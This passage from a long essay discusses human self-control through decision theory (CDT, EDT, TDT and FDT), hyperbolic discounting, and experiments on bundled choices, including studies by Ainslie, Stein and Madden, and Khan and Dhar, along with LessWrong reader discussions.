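| Why later choices match today's | CDT | EDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's act forms a habit or sets a precedent | Resist if the effect is large enough | Resist if the effect is large enough | Resist if the effect is large enough |
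| A fixed trait lies behind both | Give in | Resist if the sign is strong enough | Give in |
| The same computation runs each time | Give in | Resist | Resist |

A real person probably has all of these connections at once. Suppose that workers who stop today stop at 70% of later breaks, while those who give in today stop at 40%. Suppose also that habit accounts for 1 point of this 30-point gap, shared reasoning for 9 and temperament for 20. Under CDT, *d* is 1 point, so stopping is worth only 200 × 0.01 = 2, and the worker watches the second episode. Under TDT, *d* is 10 points and stopping is worth 20. Under EDT, *d* is 30 points and stopping is worth 60.

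If shared reasoning accounted for only 2 points of the gap, *d* would be 3 points under TDT, which would then recommend the same choice as CDT. So the worker can't apply TDT without estimating how much of their consistency comes from reasoning and how much from temperament, and few people could do better than guess.

### Ahmed's argument from evidence

The philosopher Arif Ahmed thinks evidence alone may be enough. His chapter *Self-Control and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2018) appears in the collection that Pettigrew reviewed. On Pettigrew's account, Ahmed's worker prefers to give in this time but not at any later break, because a second episode is tempting only when it's about to start. If stopping now made the worker likely enough to stop in future, the worker would prefer to stop now. Ahmed doubts that stopping now does much to cause future stopping, but he thinks it's likely to be evidence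 of it. EDT may then tell the worker to stop, where CDT would tell the worker to give in.

Ahmed's worker can stop without acting against any present preference, because what they want now includes a year of productive breaks. In the introduction to the same collection, José Luis Bermúdez explains that a rational agent in classical decision theory considers only the utilities they assign at the moment of choice. Ahmed's worker follows this rule, unlike an agent who makes a resolute choice.

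Pettigrew remarks that someone who is sure that reason requires resisting temptation can treat the argument as support for EDT, while someone who already accepts EDT can use it to conclude that reason requires resisting. The argument is less useful to someone who doubts both claims.

Causal theorists object that the worker is managing the news. Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, says the underlying question is whether an act's high correlation with something desirable is a good enough motive for it. If temperament makes the worker stop, the next 200 breaks will go the same way whatever the worker does now. The worker would be sacrificing 10 points to get an encouraging forecast, like someone who gives up gum to feel more confident about their throat.

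But people who give up gum for this reason end up worse off than if they had gone on chewing it. A worker who follows Ahmed's reasoning, by contrast, stops at every break and so gets the productive year they wanted. A causal theorist can reply that each day's restraint produced only that day's benefit. The same dispute arises over Newcomb's boxes, and pointing to the policy's good results won't persuade anyone who rejected that argument there.

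A more practical difficulty is that one more choice may not be much evidence. Suppose the worker has some fixed chance of stopping at each break, doesn't know what it is, and initially thought every value equally likely. After *n* breaks, their estimate of that chance will be 1/(*n* + 3) higher if they stop today than if they give in. On the first break, the estimate becomes 67% if they stop and 33% if they give in. After a hundred breaks, the difference is about 1 percentage point. With the numbers used above, the evidence is too weak to justify stopping once the worker has had more than 17 breaks.

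So the argument is strongest for someone without much of a record, but people who want to break a habit usually have a long one. This matters less if they have found a new way of thinking about the choice, because their old record is then weaker evidence of what they will do. Mowshowitz had bought garlic knots on many afternoons, but never after asking himself whether he would rather have the full effect of never having bought any.

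### Does TDT add anything?

Several readers thought Mowshowitz hadn't needed TDT. One pointed out that he was following a strategy of eating too many calories every day, and only had to notice this and compare it with other strategies. Another said he had just needed a way to convince himself. A third replied that TDT is at least meant to be a method of choosing how to act, but thought CDT would have given the same advice. A fourth credited the way he had put the question, because someone who finds it hard to picture the future may find it easier to picture a present in which they had always behaved differently.

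The last suggestion may well be right about what changed Mowshowitz's behaviour. But CDT gives the same advice only if the agent can choose a strategy and be sure of carrying it out. Otherwise the agent chooses only what to do now, a case another reader worked through. If one day's dieting makes almost no difference, then eating the knots today is better than not eating them, whatever the agent does later. An agent that follows CDT therefore eats them, while one that follows EDT, TDT or UDT goes on the diet.

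Comparing strategies also doesn't rule out making an exception for today. The doughnut reader compared eating a doughnut every working day with eating none at all, but a third strategy is to eat one today and none from tomorrow. The reader would gain less than an ounce. For someone standing in front of the doughnuts, this strategy is better than both of the others, and it is the one Pollock's tired runner chose. But it will look just as good tomorrow, when following it would mean eating another doughnut.

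TDT gives a reason to reject the strategy of making an exception just today. If tomorrow's self will go through the same reasoning, it will also conclude "just today", so the agent is choosing between making the exception every day and never making it. Someone who has repeatedly put off a diet can learn from experience that they usually fail to start tomorrow. TDT adds that today's reasoning is an instance of the reasoning that keeps failing, so they can't treat tomorrow's lapse as somebody else's doing.

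The reader who described selves with different preferences as different agents thought that TDT mattered for this reason. Suppose that eating garlic bread gives 3 points of pleasure to the self who eats it and costs every self 2 points in weight. With one self on Monday and another on Tuesday, the payoffs (Monday's first) are:

| | Tuesday's self abstains | Tuesday's self eats |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's self abstains | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
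| Monday's self eats | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each self gains a point by eating, whatever the other does, yet both would rather have two days without garlic bread than two days with it. Comparing long-run strategies doesn't solve the problem, because neither self can choose for both days. Yudkowsky's theory recommends cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if the players' reasoning is linked closely enough. Monday's and Tuesday's selves are good candidates, because both prefer to eat now and abstain later.

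Monday's self chooses before Tuesday's self does, though. If Monday's self abstained, Tuesday's self can enjoy the benefit and eat anyway. Tuesday's self is then in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker at the cash machine, and abstains only if it reasons as a TDT agent would.

The link is also weaker between a person who is tempted and the same person making plans. Someone writing a diet plan after a large breakfast isn't facing the question they will face outside the pizza place at five o'clock, and the two may honestly reach different answers. Mowshowitz made his decision on the way to buy the knots, when he already wanted them, so he was answering the same question his later selves would face.

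Other writers have approached the same conflict without TDT. *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* starts from the observation that decision theory suggests people will always give in to temptation, so their self-control needs explaining. In team reasoning, members of a group ask what "we" should do. The philosopher Natalie Gold applies this to the successive selves of one person. If Monday's and Tuesday's selves reasoned as a team, both would abstain.

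Thoma raises a dilemma for theories of this sort. If the selves are separate, rationality can't require them to think as a team, just as it doesn't require an employee to think that way about all their coworkers. If they are stages of one person, it isn't clear why today's preferences don't replace yesterday's.

Pettigrew proposes a middle position, based on activist groups whose members take turns being in charge. Whoever is in charge may give their own wishes some extra weight but must also consider everyone else's. In the coffee break case, the worker's earlier and later selves want to stop after one episode, and only the self in between wants a second. If all three care equally strongly, the tempted self may watch the second episode only if its wishes get more weight than those of the other two combined.

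## Why choosing for a whole series favours the larger, later reward

The worker on the coffee break wants to stop after one episode at every break except the present one. Discounting, which means valuing a reward less the longer the wait for it, can produce these preferences even in someone who is not confused about the value of television. If extra delay matters a lot when a reward is close and much less when it is far off, a second episode will be tempting only when it is about to start.

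A common formula for this kind of discounting is

*V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*)

where *A* is the amount of the reward, *D* is the delay, *k* is the person's impatience and *V* is what the reward is worth to them now. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. Ainslie reports that it fits the choices of people and animals better than exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics, under which a reward loses the same share of its remaining value with each further day of delay. Some adults do handle money as though they discounted exponentially. Ainslie thinks they learned this as a rule, since infants and animals discount steeply.

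### Three chances to wait

*Choice bundling, unpacked* (Stein and Madden, 2021) gives the example of someone with a *k* of 0.003 per day who can have $500 now or $1,000 in a year. The immediate $500 keeps its full value. The delayed $1,000 is worth 1,000/(1 + 0.003 × 365), or $477.33, so the person takes the $500.

Now suppose the same choice comes up three times, a year apart, and the person has to choose today for all three occasions. They can have either $500 now, in one year and in two years, or $1,000 in one, two and three years. Choosing once for a whole series is called bundling. The table shows what each reward is worth today, both to this person and to an exponential discounter who also values $1,000 in a year at $477.33.

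| Occasion | $500, hyperbolic | $1,000, hyperbolic | $500, exponential | $1,000, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $500.00 | $477.33 | $500.00 | $477.33 |
| In one year | $238.66 | $313.48 | $238.66 | $227.84 |
| In two years | $156.74 | $233.37 | $113.92 | $108.75 |
| All three | $895.40 | $1,024.18 | $852.58 | $813.92 |

The hyperbolic discounter takes the $500 when choosing once but the larger rewards when choosing for all three occasions together, although the amounts and the person's impatience are the same. Since $1,000 is twice $500, the person prefers to wait whenever the extra year's delay removes less than half of a reward's value. The first year of delay removes 52% of the value, the second removes 34% of what remains, and the third removes 26% of what remains after that. Taking the $500 is therefore better only on the first occasion, and the combined advantage of waiting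 on the other two outweighs the advantage of taking it.

The same person will change their mind as each $500 approaches. By the formula, they prefer to wait for the $1,000 while the $500 is more than about 32 days away, and they prefer the $500 once it is closer than that.

The exponential discounter values a reward 52% less for each year of delay. In both of their columns, each value is the one above it multiplied by the same number, so each $1,000 is worth about 95% as much to them as the $500 it is paired with. The totals have the same ratio, however many occasions are added. An exponential discounter who takes $500 today is therefore also content to take $500 on all the other occasions.

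This helps to explain why multiplying everything by 250 could change the doughnut eater's mind. For a hyperbolic discounter standing in front of the doughnuts, only this morning's doughnut is close enough to be tempting. The other 249 are far enough in the future that the discounter would rather not eat them.

Many economists use a compromise called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which reduces the value of every delayed reward by a fixed proportion and then discounts it exponentially. It can also produce the switch to the larger, later reward. Someone who halves the value of anything delayed, and then takes off another 10% for each year of delay, values $1,000 in a year at $450 and so prefers $500 now. But if they choose once for all three occasions, they prefer to wait, because waiting each time is worth $1,219.50 to them in total and not waiting is worth $927.50.

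Ainslie objects that this works only for people who already discount slowly over the long run, and that their patience is part of what needs explaining. Suppose someone is so impatient that a reward of 10 units is worth only 1 unit when it is ten days away. Four such rewards, ten days apart, are worth 2.15 units together if the person discounts hyperbolically but only 1.11 if they discount exponentially. With ten rewards, the hyperbolic total rises to 3.08, while the exponential total is still 1.11 because even many distant rewards add almost nothing under steep exponential discounting.

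### Just this once

If someone else offers only the two complete series, the person in Stein and Madden's example chooses to wait. A person deciding alone can also make an exception for today, as the doughnut eater could, by taking $500 now and waiting on both later occasions:

$500 + $313.48 + $233.37 = $1,046.85

This is $22.67 better than waiting every time. Ainslie recognises the problem, which will recur when the second $500 becomes available. Someone who makes the same exception each time ends up with $500 on all three occasions. Today they value that outcome at $895.40, which is less than they value either plan that includes waiting.

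Stein and Madden don't consider the mixed plan, but their figures show what it would take to make waiting today worthwhile. Waiting costs the person $22.67. On the two later occasions, the larger rewards are worth $546.85 today and the smaller ones $395.40, a difference of $151.45. As in the coffee-break calculation, let *d* be the amount by which waiting today raises the chance of waiting on each later occasion. Waiting today is then the better choice if

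151.45*d* > 22.67

which means that *d* has to be more than about 0.15, or 15 percentage points. If the person would wait half the time after taking the $500, they should wait today only if doing so would raise that to at least 65%.

A longer series makes the requirement easier to meet. With one later occasion, waiting today would have to raise the chance of waiting then by 30 points, but with eight, 5 points are enough. For people with daily temptations, even a weak connection between today and other days may therefore be enough.

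Here the discounting formula gives the value of each later success, which was an assumption in the coffee break example. The formula doesn't determine whether *d* is large enough.

### Recursive self-prediction

Ainslie answers the "just this once" problem by starting from people's uncertainty about themselves. Someone who sometimes keeps resolutions and sometimes breaks them doesn't know what they will do next time, and what they do now is good evidence. They may therefore see today's choice as a test case. If they take the $500, they will expect to get fewer of the larger rewards later, and they feel that loss at once. Ainslie calls this recursive self-prediction, because the person's choice and their forecast depend on each other.

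A lower expectation can also lead to lapses. Refusing a drink is worth the effort to a recovering alcoholic largely because it is part of staying sober. After one drink, the alcoholic may no longer expect to stay sober, and so has less reason to refuse the next. Ainslie compares a person's successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, except that a later self defects because the earlier lapse makes its own cooperation seem like a wasted effort, not because it wants to punish the earlier self.

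Two people with the same impatience can therefore behave differently. If one believes that waiting today will make them 20 percentage points more likely to wait on each of the two later occasions, waiting is worth 0.2 × $151.45, or $30.29. That is more than the $22.67 it costs, so they wait. If the other believes the difference is only 10 points, waiting is worth $15.15 to them, so they take the $500. Both may then find their beliefs confirmed. Ainslie accepts that, on this theory, nobody can predict what a person will choose from the rewards alone.

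A thought experiment known as Monterosso's problem isolates the role of the forecast. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now, refusing the cigarette seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, smoking it seems harmless. In both cases *d* is zero, because her choice now doesn't change the forecast. She has a strong reason to refuse the cigarette only while her future smoking is in doubt.

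A series with a known end is a problem for this theory. On the last of the three occasions, the person has no later rewards to protect, so they will take the $500. If they foresee this, they know that waiting on the second occasion won't make them wait on the third, so they will take the $500 then too. By the same reasoning, they take it today. Cooperation fails in the same way in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when both players know which round is the last. Most real temptations have no fixed final occasion, but a complete theory should explain why a person's record matters to them even when they know the series will end.

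### A reputation with oneself

In *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole find Ainslie "elusive" about why misbehaving today should make people more likely to misbehave tomorrow, and they offer an explanation. In their model, people don't know how strong their willpower is. They feel it while resisting a craving, but afterwards they can't accurately recall how bad the craving was. They can remember whether they gave in, and they use that to judge what kind of person they are.

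In each of the model's two periods, a person decides whether to try to resist a temptation. If they try, they later either hold out or give up. In an invented example, not trying is worth 6 points. Trying and giving up is worth 7, because some restraint is better than none. Holding out has a benefit of 15 and a downside of 5, so it is worth 10.

During a craving, the discomfort of holding out feels greater than 5 points. Suppose it feels like 7 to a strong-willed person and 8.5 to a weak-willed one. Holding out brings 8 points more benefit than giving up, so the strong-willed person holds out. The weak-willed person would give up if this were the only occasion.

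But giving up affects whether they will try next time. Not trying offers immediate pleasure, which makes its 6 points feel like 8 at the moment of decision. The person will therefore try in the second period only if they expect more than 8 points from it. If *r* is their estimate of the chance that they are strong-willed, they try when

10*r* + 7(1 − *r*) > 8

or when *r* is more than one third. Someone who remembers giving up knows that they are weak-willed, so they don't try, and they get 6 points when they could have had 7.

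For a weak-willed person in the first period, holding out feels half a point worse than giving up. Giving up will lose them a point in the second period, but only if they remember it. So as long as they began with enough confidence to try again, they should hold out if the chance of remembering a lapse is more than one half. They hold out, as a strong-willed person would, so that they can keep believing they might be strong-willed.

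In Bénabou and Tirole's model, self-control is easier for people who already have some confidence in their willpower, because they have a reputation to lose. Keeping a record of one's behaviour helps by making lapses harder to forget. The model also implies that strict parents can leave a child with less self-control as an adult, because good behaviour under compulsion teaches the child nothing about their own willpower. Fear of looking weak can also make people too rigid, so that they treat trivial choices as tests and hold back when it does them no good. Bénabou and Tirole give miserliness, workaholism and anorexia as examples.

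The model shows how people could care about their record even when they know which period is the last. In the second period, the weak-willed person tries only if their reputation is still intact after the first. They then give up, but are still better off for having tried.

The later self remembers what the earlier self did and responds to it. This makes the link between the two occasions causal, so even a causal decision theorist can hold out for the sake of their reputation. But the effect depends on poor memory. People who could recall exactly how strong the craving had felt would already know their own willpower, and would learn nothing more from whether they had given in.

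### What happens in the person's head

It isn't obvious that people make such forecasts when they turn down a drink. Bulley and Schacter's *Increasing resolution in the mechanisms of resolve* (2021), a reply to a later article by Ainslie, criticises him for leaving the mental process too vague. On his account, self-prediction may be an explicit bargain with oneself, a vague awareness, or something a person doesn't recognise as self-prediction.

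Bulley and Schacter worry that this makes the theory hard to refute. Suppose people in an experiment turn down a piece of chocolate and explain that even one piece does some harm, without mentioning what they might do tomorrow. That looks like evidence against self-prediction, but a defender could say they were bargaining with their later selves without knowing it.

One suggestion is to make the theory of resolve specific enough to test. A person who puts down a glass of wine on a weeknight might be vividly imagining a future failure, or might simply know that one exception tends to lead to others. If resolve depends on imagining, it should involve the brain network used both to remember the past and to picture the future. People with damage to the hippocampus, who often have trouble imagining the future, should then find it hard to start a new resolution but less hard to keep up an old habit.

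This objection concerns whether people see a link between today's choice and later ones, and whether seeing it changes what they do. It doesn't affect the discounting arithmetic, which shows when such a link would make waiting worthwhile.

### Free, suggested and forced choices

The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested both steps in 2001. As Bénabou and Tirole describe the study, they first used auctions to find a pair of sums that produced a preference reversal in each of their student volunteers. A student would prefer the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but would prefer the larger sum in 16 days to the smaller one in 10. Kirby and Guastello then offered the choice again, to be repeated 10, 20, 30 and 40 days later, under one of three conditions:

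- In the free condition, students could choose differently each time, and 33% now chose the larger sum.
- In the suggested condition, they were equally free, but the experimenters told them that today's choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. Here 46% chose the larger sum.
- In the forced condition, a single choice settled all five occasions, and 84% chose the larger sum.

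Students in the free and forced conditions could get the same five larger rewards at the same times. The conditions differed in whether choosing to wait today guaranteed waiting later, and in whether students could take the smaller, sooner reward just once. The gap between 33% and 84% suggests that most of these students wanted to wait every time, but that far fewer would start without a guarantee that they would continue.

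The suggestion closed only a small part of the gap, and with so few students the 13-point difference could have been due to chance. Kirby and Guastello also ran the experiment with slices of pizza and found the same pattern. Stein and Madden report that the suggestion had a statistically significant effect in the pizza version.

The 33% in the free condition is weaker evidence than it looks. All the students had started out preferring the smaller sum, so any change of mind could only be towards patience. The auctions had also found smaller sums that each student only just preferred to the larger ones, so some students might have answered differently if asked again, even without hearing about any later choices.

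In *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling* (2011), Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues used similar suggestions and forced choices with 30 regular smokers and 30 non-smokers, who made four decisions about money two weeks apart. They reasoned that smokers might be less inclined to see a choice as part of a series, since each cigarette is one of thousands, and so might benefit more from a reminder. Stein and Madden report that merely suggesting to the smokers that their present choices predicted their future ones made them significantly more likely to choose the larger, later sums.

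Researchers have tried many other ways to make people more patient with money. Scholten, Scheres and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, reviewed 98 studies and concluded that the rate at which people discount later rewards depends heavily on context and can be reduced. They thought the most promising methods were those that draw people's attention to the future.

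### How well the formula predicts forced choices

Another weakness of the early experiments is that people might have been more patient with a bundle simply because it was worth more. Five payments add up to more money than one, and people tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones.

Stein and Madden avoided this by keeping the totals the same. They asked 252 people online to choose between $500 now and $1,000 later, then split the same totals into three or nine payments. With three payments, people chose between three instalments of about $167 starting now and three of about $333 starting later. They adjusted the delay until each person found the two options about equally attractive. On average, people would accept a delay of 266 days for the single larger payment, 443 days before each of three payments, and 715 days before each of nine.

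The formula fits the data fairly well. It predicts that someone who would wait 266 days for a single payment would wait about 407 days with three payments and about 650 with nine. The observed averages were slightly longer, but Stein and Madden found no statistically significant difference from the predictions. They also couldn't show that the observed and predicted waits were equivalent, because individuals varied so much.

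The money was hypothetical, and some of the choices were hard to take literally. For example, at the average delay for nine payments, the last larger payment would arrive more than 17 years later.

The same research group next tested whether bundling also works for losses, which matters because much of the harm from smoking is a loss of health. In *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022) recruited 302 people who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day. About half chose between hypothetical gains, and the rest chose between losing a smaller sum sooner and losing $900 later. Bundles of three or nine choices made both groups give more weight to the later amounts, so the second group became more willing to accept a small loss early to avoid a larger one later.

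The effect was stronger for losses than for gains, and Stein and colleagues suggest that bundling might help smokers more if it emphasised the harms of continuing to smoke, though they didn't test this on smoking. Nearly a fifth of their participants faced at least one delay beyond their life expectancy, but excluding them made little difference to the results.

Bundling works on animals too. Ainslie and John Monterosso let rats choose between a small amount of sugar water sooner and a larger amount later. The rats picked the larger amount more often when one choice covered the next three trials than when they chose trial by trial. The rats presumably weren't comparing policies or thinking about their own character, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on either.

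These experiments support the first half of Ainslie's theory, that a series of delayed rewards can be worth more than a series of immediate ones even when a single delayed reward isn't. They provide much less evidence about whether people can keep a resolution. In a forced bundle, the person decides once and the experimenter carries out that decision, much as Ulysses' crew did, so the person never has to turn down the second $500 when it arrives.

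### When the next choice becomes an excuse

Thinking about later occasions can also make people less patient. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, offered 132 business students 100 rupees immediately or 175 rupees two weeks later for completing a survey. Among students who knew of only one survey, 37% took the smaller sum. Among those who knew they would get the same choice again a month later, 65% took it. Like the students in Kirby and Guastello's free condition, they could choose freely each time, but Khan and Dhar hadn't selected them for preferring the smaller sum, so the study could detect a change in either direction.

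The change was largest among people who had scored high on a test of self-control. The share of them taking the immediate money rose from 21% to 64%. About two-thirds of the low scorers took it in either case.

Khan and Dhar found the same with films, magazines and snacks. They think people expect to behave better next time and so feel less guilty about indulging now. In one experiment, women chose between serious and light magazines in two successive weeks. Of those asked to predict their second choice, 67% expected to pick a serious magazine, but only 36% of a separate group that made the second choice picked one.

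Someone who is confident they will be good next week, whatever they do today, is like the smoker whom the angel told she would never smoke again. The discounting formula implies that they should treat today's choice as if it stood alone. Khan and Dhar's participants went further and indulged more than people who had only one choice to make.

A snack version of the experiment comes close to a laboratory test of the angel's two stories. Khan and Dhar offered 160 women a large cookie or a plain fat-free yogurt. Among women who knew of no further snack, 47.5% took the cookie. Among those who knew they would have the same choice the following week, 70% did. In a third group, who were told that next week's snack would be yogurt, 90% took the cookie. In a fourth group, who were told it would be a cookie, 42.5% did.

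In the last two groups, today's choice could not affect next week's snack, so the formula predicts that both would choose like the women with a single choice. The women who expected a cookie did, but those who expected yogurt apparently treated it as permission to have a cookie today. In an earlier experiment, Khan and Dhar had found that women expected to feel less guilty about a cookie when they would have the same choice again. That fits this explanation, but the additive formula has no term for guilt.

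Khan and Dhar then borrowed Kirby and Guastello's suggestion. They told some participants that if they chose a cookie today, they would probably choose one next week too, because they would be in the same situation. Only 53% of this group took the cookie, compared with 90% of those who knew about next week's choice but hadn't heard the suggestion, and 47% of those with only one choice. The suggestion stopped people from using next week as an excuse, but it didn't make them more restrained than people with only one choice.

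## Which later situations count as the same decision

A friend who knows Mowshowitz's policy, "I won't buy garlic knots on the way home," can predict what he will do at the pizza place on Tuesday, but not what he will do if someone serves garlic knots at a wedding. To predict behavior from a policy, people need to know which situations it covers. A person deciding whether to abstain today needs to know this too, because the number of similar occasions affects how much today's choice is worth. In the choice between $500 now and $1,000 in a year, waiting today was worthwhile only if it made later waiting 5 percentage points more likely when eight later occasions counted, or 30 points more likely when only one did.

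### When the inputs differ

TDT and FDT treat two choices as exactly linked only when the same function receives the same input. Topper takes the input to be the whole structure of the problem. A program can receive identical input twice, but a person may pass the pizza place hungry on Tuesday, upset after an argument on Wednesday, and on Thursday remembering that they gave in twice that week, so strictly speaking, the three choices have different inputs.

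Yudkowsky and Soares say that if a predictor's model of an agent is inaccurate, the link between prediction and choice is "weakened, but not eliminated". They compare this to two calculators doing the same calculation, one of which might show a wrong answer because a cosmic ray has struck its circuits. But being hungrier on Wednesday is more like being given a different calculation, such as 678 times 988 instead of 678 times 987, than like making an error.

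Different calculations can still give the same answer to a rough enough question. The two products, 669,864 and 669,186, are both over 600,000. Similarly, hunger and mood matter only if they change what the person does. If someone has far better reasons to walk past the pizza place than to go in, a little more hunger makes no difference, and TDT can treat the afternoons as identical. If the choice is close, small differences can change it. People tend to need willpower for close choices, so the assumption that the afternoons are identical is least safe when they most want to rely on it.

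Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single act. A single policy can cover every afternoon, however much the inputs vary, and still treat some afternoons differently, as in "Go in when very hungry, otherwise walk past." An agent that could carry out any policy would pick the best one, even if it had exceptions. A person can't rely on carrying out every policy they can describe, so they have to ask which of their choices will actually turn out the same way.

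When only some occasions match, it is natural to count only those. The reader with the doughnut habit multiplied one doughnut by 250 working days and got 13 pounds a year. If the same reasoning would determine the choice on only 100 of those mornings, the total falls to about 5 pounds and $75. The reader would have been unhappy to gain even five pounds, so the conclusion still holds. But neither theory includes a method for counting the matching occasions. Yudkowsky and Soares set aside the question of how an agent works out what depends on its decision function.

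### A novel by 365 authors

*The Solitaire Principle*, by the blogger alkjash, treats one person over a year as 365 "very weakly dependent" agents, one for each day. In one example, the person will finish a novel if at least 300 of these agents write a page. The first day's agent expects only half of the others to write, so it decides the novel will never get finished and watches Netflix.

Whether starting is sensible depends on how the days are connected. If each of the other 364 days is like a separate coin toss, there is practically no chance of getting the other 299 pages needed. If all the days go the same way, there is an even chance of getting them. In both cases the agent should expect 182 more pages on average, so a forecast that it will write on half of the other days doesn't settle whether to start.

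A reader replied with the example of a novelist who ignores the other days when deciding whether to write. She judges that a novel is the most valuable thing she could be working on, writes her page and trusts her later selves to use the same judgement. They mostly agree with her, and she finishes after 753 days, having also done other valuable things. This works if a day's writing seems worthwhile whenever she considers it. It is less helpful to someone outside a pizza place, who will always find that day's garlic knots more attractive than the tiny amount of weight they would lose by skipping them.

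The same blogger later raised three objections to applying TDT in real life. One is that different motives are in charge at different times. The blogger pictures a person as a loose group of "spirits", each serving a need such as hunger, friendship or curiosity. Only one or two of them make decisions at any moment, and they can have different beliefs and values. Two of the blogger's friends reliably brought out a spiteful side, and so did watching a season of *Game of Thrones* on a 13-hour flight, which left the blogger in a nasty mood for a day. Other sides of a person may appear only when they meet old school friends. The worker on the coffee break can foresee wanting a second episode, but it is much harder to make a resolution on behalf of a mood that might not return for a year.

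People also redraw the boundary of what counts as similar. A doughnut in the office on Tuesday may also be the last one in the box at a colleague's leaving party. Both descriptions are true, but as one of 250 office doughnuts it stands for 13 pounds, and as the only doughnut at this colleague's party it stands for less than an ounce. Someone who wants to eat it has a motive to choose the narrower description. The blogger calls this "conceptual gerrymandering" and thinks that stating the boundaries clearly helps but doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can list every detail that might later seem important. Even reading an article can make two situations that once seemed alike look different.

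TDT's objection to making an exception "just today" partly answers this. It implies that a person with an excuse should count every day when they would have an equally good one. One LessWrong reader does this when tempted to break a rule, and keeps to it if such excuses would come up often enough to make the rule useless. The reader considers this the standard FDT approach and has found it helpful in dieting.

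The remaining objection is that each choice changes the person who makes it. *Magic Brain Juice*, another of the blogger's posts, argues that every action causes some unintended self-modification, so going to the gym makes it easier to decide to go again. The blogger compares this to exposure therapy, where repeatedly facing a fear reduces it, and warns that the same process wears down aversions worth keeping. Someone who tells a small lie for a client, for example, may find the next one easier. A reader added that a bad enough experience can have the opposite effect. If Tuesday's choice alters the person who chooses on Wednesday, the two are not running quite the same computation. But Tuesday's choice then affects Wednesday's causally, through habit, and even CDT counts effects of that kind.

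Another reader pointed out that deliberate choice is unusual, since people on a diet make conscious decisions on only a small fraction of the occasions when they eat. Someone who stops to reason about a doughnut has the time and willpower to do so that morning, but can't assume they will every other morning. If they would reason this carefully on only 20 mornings a year, eating a doughnut on each of them would add about one pound of body weight and cost about $15, which some people would happily accept. But the effects of deliberation may last, as they did for the reader with the doughnut habit, who needed to repeat the reasoning less and less often.

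### A tenth of the value

The blogger suggests crediting one decision with a tenth of the value of always making it, rather than treating it as though it settled every similar decision. Under this rule, which the blogger calls the Ten Percent Shift, a person who would lose 100 pounds by always refusing snacks should count one refusal as a loss of 10 pounds, and can count the whole benefit only after refusing ten times in a row.

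The blogger illustrates the rule with a person who wants to go to the gym every day. The first visit takes 100 units of willpower, the next takes 90, the one after that 80, and so on until a visit takes none. The blogger puts the total at 500 units, but 100 + 90 + … + 10 comes to 550. If each visit instead took 10% less willpower than the one before it (100, 90, 81 and so on), the habit would always take some willpower, and the total would approach 1,000 units.

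The exact percentage can reverse a decision, although the blogger calls it irrelevant. The worker on the coffee break should stop only if stopping is worth more than the 10 points from a second episode. At 10%, stopping is worth 20 points, a tenth of the value of stopping at all 200 later breaks, so the worker should stop. One reader thought a figure nearer 1% matched their own experience. At 1%, stopping is worth only 2 points, so the worker should watch the second episode.

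The blogger also argues that someone who has made the same decision ten times will have made it in a range of moods and settings, and can then commit to it for all the moods and settings in between. This is plausible for moods that recur every week. But ten working mornings in a row may be much alike, and they are unlikely to include the mood that returns when someone sees old school friends.

### Bright lines and birthday cigarettes

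Recursive self-prediction also requires people to know which of their choices to compare. Ainslie (2009), in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, emphasises the value of a bright line, a boundary that a person can't move once without inviting further moves. A recovering alcoholic can use the line between some drinking and none, but a dieter has to eat something, and so has only the limits of a particular diet. Those lines are less bright because another diet's limits would do just as well.

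People can sometimes make an exception to a rule and still keep the rule. Ainslie gives the example of a smoker who allows herself a cigarette on her birthday. This can work if she can distinguish this exception from excuses that would come up too often. Her birthday comes once a year and she can't move it to a day when she has a craving, whereas she might have a hard day at work a hundred times a year.

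A rare occasion can still make a bad exception. Suppose a woman who has quit smoking wants to allow herself a cigarette on her birthday because it comes only once a year. The fourteenth of March also comes only once a year, but if she smokes because it is the fourteenth, she can smoke the next day because it is the fifteenth. The exception needs a reason that she couldn't adapt to most other days. Even then, the birthday cigarette might revive her physical craving, however carefully she words the rule.

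In a LessWrong discussion of when to break one's own rules, one reader argued that exceptions don't really exist, because a person's actual rule includes whatever tests they use to decide when the stated rule doesn't apply. If someone has sworn off cookies and then comes across some that many people consider the best in the state, they should either refuse them or adopt a new rule that allows them. Another reader suggested a rule of eating only cookies one has never tried before. That rule might work well in a small town but would hardly restrain someone who lived near a large bakery. To guard against endless revisions, the person should check their rules from time to time and simplify any that have become too complicated.

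People can't always state the tests they use, though. Someone's rule may be "no cookies, unless I judge otherwise", and they may lose something important if they try to write that judgement down. Such a rule could serve them well, but it makes their behavior harder for other people, and their own earlier selves, to predict. A vegetarian in the same discussion preferred a strict rule. They could tell a lobster from a cow, but found it easier to go by the label on the food than to reconsider each case.

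### What one lapse predicts

If refusing a doughnut today amounts to refusing every doughnut, then eating one today should amount to eating them all. Taken literally, TDT implies that a single lapse shows what the computation will output every morning. But tomorrow's self will remember the lapse, and this new input may change the output. Because the link between days is loose, a lapse doesn't commit someone to eating doughnuts every day, and refusing one doughnut doesn't settle the matter for good.

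Ainslie argues that a dieter who eats a piece of chocolate, like an alcoholic who takes one drink, loses confidence in her resolution. Just finding a loophole can weaken that confidence, because she may later decide that using it was a lapse. As evidence that beliefs matter here, Ainslie cites Maisto, Lauerman and Adesso (1977), who found that alcoholics' craving followed the belief that they had drunk alcohol, not the alcohol itself.

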